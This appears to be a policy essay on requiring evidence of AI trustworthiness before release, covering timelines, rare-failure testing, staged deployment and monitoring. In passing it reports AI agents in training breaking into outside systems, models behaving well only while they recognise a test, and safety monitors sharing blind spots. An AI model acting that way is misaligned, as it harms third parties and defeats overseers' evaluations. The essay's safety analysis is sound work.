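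OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that predicting the next word is, on average, as hard as choosing among eight equally likely words, so lower is better. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the numbers are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures. A developer could stay below a perplexity threshold while its models became much more capable by other means, so the thresholds would have to depend heavily on the other evaluations that OpenAI wants to use alongside perplexity.

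| Version | What must come first | Who decides | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | Proof that the system won't cross red lines | A regulator | Sale |
| Marcus and Davis | Common sense, understanding and sound engineering | Not settled | Reliance on the system |
| October 2025 statement | Scientific consensus and public support | Scientists and the public | Development of superintelligence |
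| Safety case for deployment | A defensible argument for a stated use | A reviewer in the company or government | That use |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Documented training, containment and monitoring | OpenAI, for now | Further reinforcement learning |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Adequate safeguards for the next threshold | Not settled | Crossing the threshold |

The versions disagree most about who decides whether to release a model. The second premise calls for independent checking, and OpenAI accepts part of this. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. But under the federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June, a government body would test the most capable models and recommend changes, without the power to approve or block a release (thezvi quotes the wording in *OpenAI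 Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). OpenAI's proposed international standards wouldn't automatically create licensing or pre-release approval either, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. Russell's comparison with medicines requires more than these plans, which would let a company release a model even if an independent body found the evidence inadequate, though the company might face penalties afterwards.

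### How much time there is

Suppose that the methods for showing AGI to be trustworthy will be ready in 2039, a date invented for illustration. The LEAP experts give AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039. Their forecast therefore implies about a 20% chance (0.80 × 0.25) that AGI arrives before the methods are ready. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect much less time, giving Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

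| Forecast | Chance that AI comes before the methods | If AI arrives on the median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | At least 35–65% | The methods are about 11 years late |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | Over 75% | About 8 years late |
| AI researchers (HLMI), December 2024 | Under 50% | 3 years early |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 20% | About 18 years early |
| A fifty-year estimate | 2–18% | 37 years early |

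The range in the last row comes from the record of long-range technology forecasts. If a fifty-year forecast of AGI is as accurate as long-range forecasts in general, the chance of arrival by 2039 is about 2%. If it is only as accurate as past expert judgement, the chance is 18%, close to the figure for LEAP. So even someone who expects AGI in fifty years can't assume the methods will be ready in time.

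The sooner AGI arrives, the more urgent the work is and the harder it is to finish in time. If the methods need another 12 years at the present pace, researchers would have to work three times as fast to finish by the Metaculus median of November 2030, and about 12 times as fast to finish by the end of 2027. More money and staff would help, but they can't shorten some tests, such as checking whether a system stays reliable for a year.

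The date when the methods will be ready is as uncertain as the date when AGI will arrive. On LEAP's figures, the chance that AGI comes first is 20% if the methods are ready in 2039 and 60% if they are ready in 2065. If those two dates are equally likely, the chance is 40%, double the figure for 2039. Someone who wants to reduce the risk can therefore try to speed up the methods as well as delay AGI.

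Even with fifty years to prepare, people could do only some of the work of building trust in advance. A safety engineer in 1976 could have studied redundancy and inspection, but couldn't have tested a language model. If three years of testing have to be done on AGI itself, the developer of a system built in 2076 would need to hold back a finished and very valuable product until 2079, however well people had prepared.

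Some people use the argument as a forecast, and expect AGI to arrive late because nobody will accept it until it is trustworthy. williamtp argues that most economically valuable work will stay in human hands until developers solve the trust problem. The AI Index gives this some support, since fewer than 10% of businesses use AI agents in nearly every department. But the wide use of chatbots shows that people will adopt a system that makes mistakes if it is useful enough. Developers might also deploy AGI before it is trustworthy, even if they ought to wait.

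Distrust would delay only some of the forecast milestones. LEAP's definition of AGI requires the system to be on sale, so a law against selling untested systems could delay it by years. HLMI and the Superhuman AI Researcher don't have to be on sale, so both might still arrive on time even if the public refused to use AI.

### Learning from staged use

OpenAI has long defended what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing models while the stakes are fairly low, watching what goes wrong, and using what it learns to make the next model safer. On this view, trust should come after deployment, because the evidence that a model can be trusted comes from its use.

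This is partly right. No laboratory can reproduce everything that millions of users will try. Medicines, one of Russell's own examples, reach a few hundred volunteers before they reach the public. The argument is compatible with such stages if each one exposes few people, can be reversed, and yields evidence before the next begins. OpenAI's present policy, described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), has this form. A model starts in a sealed test environment, then goes to employees, and finally to the public, with a safety review before each move. OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

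The two sides disagree about how much evidence one stage provides about the next. A model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts. A model with access to more tools has more ways to cause harm, so good behaviour with few tools is limited evidence. Developers also replace models quickly, and a year of safe use is strong evidence about the model people used but weaker evidence about its replacement. For example, OpenAI cancelled its September model less than a month after launching the predecessor, and the newer model was worse in the respects that matter most for trust.

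Staged use is probably the best source of evidence available if each stage is small and the failures it reveals are mild. But if a failure could happen only once, such as permanently losing control of a system, there would be no later stage in which to apply the lesson.

### Failures too rare to test for

Some failures are so rare that nobody could rule them out before release. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock showed this for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a self-driving car has a chance *p* of a fatal crash in each mile, the chance that it completes *n* miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that its rate is no worse than the human rate, a tester needs enough miles for that chance to fall to 5%:

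n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

With *p* at 1.09 in 100 million, *n* is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. One fatal crash along the way would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. A major software update could also change *p*, and the earlier miles would then provide little evidence about its new value.

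Trials can accumulate much faster for AI systems than for cars. To show with the same confidence that a system causes a serious failure in fewer than one in a billion tasks, a developer needs three billion tasks without a failure. A popular system that handles 100 million tasks a day would complete that many in a month. However, members of the public would be the test subjects during that month. The calculation also assumes that future tasks resemble past ones, which isn't true when an attacker searches for the one request that gets past the safeguards.

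So it would be unreasonable to require a test record that rules out every rare disaster. In industries such as aviation, engineers supplement test records by testing parts separately and adding backups. Suppose a model has two safeguards, each of which misses one dangerous action in 10,000. A developer could check each safeguard with about 30,000 trials. If the safeguards fail independently, both miss the same action only once in 100 million, a rate that would take 300 million trials to confirm directly.

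The weak point is the assumption that the safeguards fail independently. If 1% of each safeguard's misses come from a shared blind spot, both will fail about once in a million actions, a hundred times as often as if they were independent. Two monitors built from similar language models could easily share a blind spot. OpenAI also uses several layers of protection so that one can fail without disaster, and their value depends on how different they are. A reviewer of a safety case should therefore spend much of their effort looking for shared causes of failure.

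### Rivals and the cost of waiting

A developer that waits may only lose its customers to one that doesn't. Suppose three companies each plan to release a system with a 2% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 6%. If one company holds back, the chance falls to about 4%, and that company loses its customers. The public would gain much more if all three waited, but no company can make the others wait.

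Competition can also weaken safeguards after release. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi expects users and companies to remove people from the process as soon as those people stop contributing to the result, because that is cheaper. OpenAI's safety framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a clause may be realistic, but it makes each company's promise depend on what its least careful competitor does.

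The usual reply is that competition is a reason for common rules, since they would burden every company about equally. OpenAI gave this reason for its November proposal, citing the burden of its own pause. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. In the meantime, companies have shown that they will wait briefly without a law requiring it. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI's September halt to training and evaluating its most capable models lasted 11 days. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

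These pauses are good evidence that a company can stop for days or weeks, but little evidence that one would hold back a finished AGI for the eight years that the Metaculus median implies if the methods arrive in 2039. A wait that long would almost certainly need a law, and probably an agreement between governments. Russell thinks that the United States and China should stop treating AGI as a race, because nobody knows how to control a system more intelligent than people, so the winner would lose too. A government that thought the control problem was nearly solved would have no reason to agree.

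Waiting also has a price even without competitors. If AGI could cure diseases, each year of delay would cost lives. Let *p* be the chance of a disaster if developers release now, and *q* the chance after *n* years of testing. Let *H* be the harm a disaster would do, and *C* the benefit lost in each year of waiting. The wait is worthwhile if

(p − q) × H > n × C

If testing lowers the chance of disaster from 2% to 1%, and a disaster would do as much harm as the system would do good in 1,000 years, a wait of up to ten years is worthwhile. Permanent harm would be far greater and would justify a much longer wait. But if testing teaches nothing, the chance of disaster stays the same and no delay is worthwhile, so a pause needs a plan for what people will learn during it.

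Nobody knows these numbers, and people who would gain from early release tend to estimate them differently from people who would only bear the risk. Still, waiting for AGI may mean giving up less than it seems, because narrow systems can provide some of the benefits in the meantime. When asked which uses of AI excited him, Russell named AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and can do little else.

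### Harm before release

In 2026, AI agents in training or testing at leading companies broke into outside computer systems. The public didn't have access to some of the models involved, so a rule that applied only to release would not have prevented the damage.

OpenAI had partly anticipated this in its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025. Under the framework, OpenAI can't deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until safeguards have reduced the risk sufficiently. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of its internal safety group, although a board committee oversees their decisions. After the July incident, OpenAI kept many training and testing jobs paused in August until it could move them to more secure systems.

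These measures don't require anyone to trust the model. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access because it can't yet rely on them to behave well. It has also built a control system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Developers need evidence that the containment works, which is easier to test than a model's intentions. Containment becomes less useful as employees give the model access to their messages, code and internal systems. An AI that does most of a company's research would need a great deal of access.

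The argument still holds, but this objection changes its conclusion. Evidence is needed by the first use in which a system could do serious harm, which for a very capable model may come during training. This also makes the argument more demanding if timelines are short. The AI Futures forecast concerns systems that a company would first use on its own research, so the deadline for evidence could pass months before the public sees a product.

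### What depends on the date

None of the three premises mentions a year. If a system could do widespread or irreversible harm, its developer owes people evidence before exposing them to it, whether the system appears in 2027 or 2076. This duty doesn't depend on the system being AGI either. Yoshua Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report, said in February 2026 that AI might remain very strong at some tasks and weak at others, with no clear "AGI moment". He thought that dangerous abilities might already exist and called for careful scientific evaluation, according to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026). A law that took effect only when experts agreed that AGI had arrived could therefore come too late or never apply, a problem that thresholds for particular abilities avoid.

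The date affects what people should do first. With fifty years to prepare, a government could train inspectors, fund competing research on assurance, and let a regulator build a record that gives the public some reason to trust it. With four years, it would have to rely mainly on existing methods, such as containment, monitoring and outside testing, and might have to choose between accepting thin evidence of safety and forcing developers to stop. Someone confident that AGI will arrive in 2076 can see no need for a pause today and still support the same deployment thresholds as someone who expects it in 2030.

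Most people who give a late date shouldn't be that confident. Ana, the hypothetical forecaster whose median date is 2056, gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2036. She has good reason to pay for inspectors and test methods now, because they take years to develop and would still be useful if AGI came late. A long pause would be harder for her to justify, since its drawbacks would begin at once and she thinks the danger is probably decades away. She could instead support a rule that stops development only when a model crosses a stated threshold without adequate safeguards. Such a rule would already be in force if AGI came early, and it may restrict little for many years if she is right about the date.
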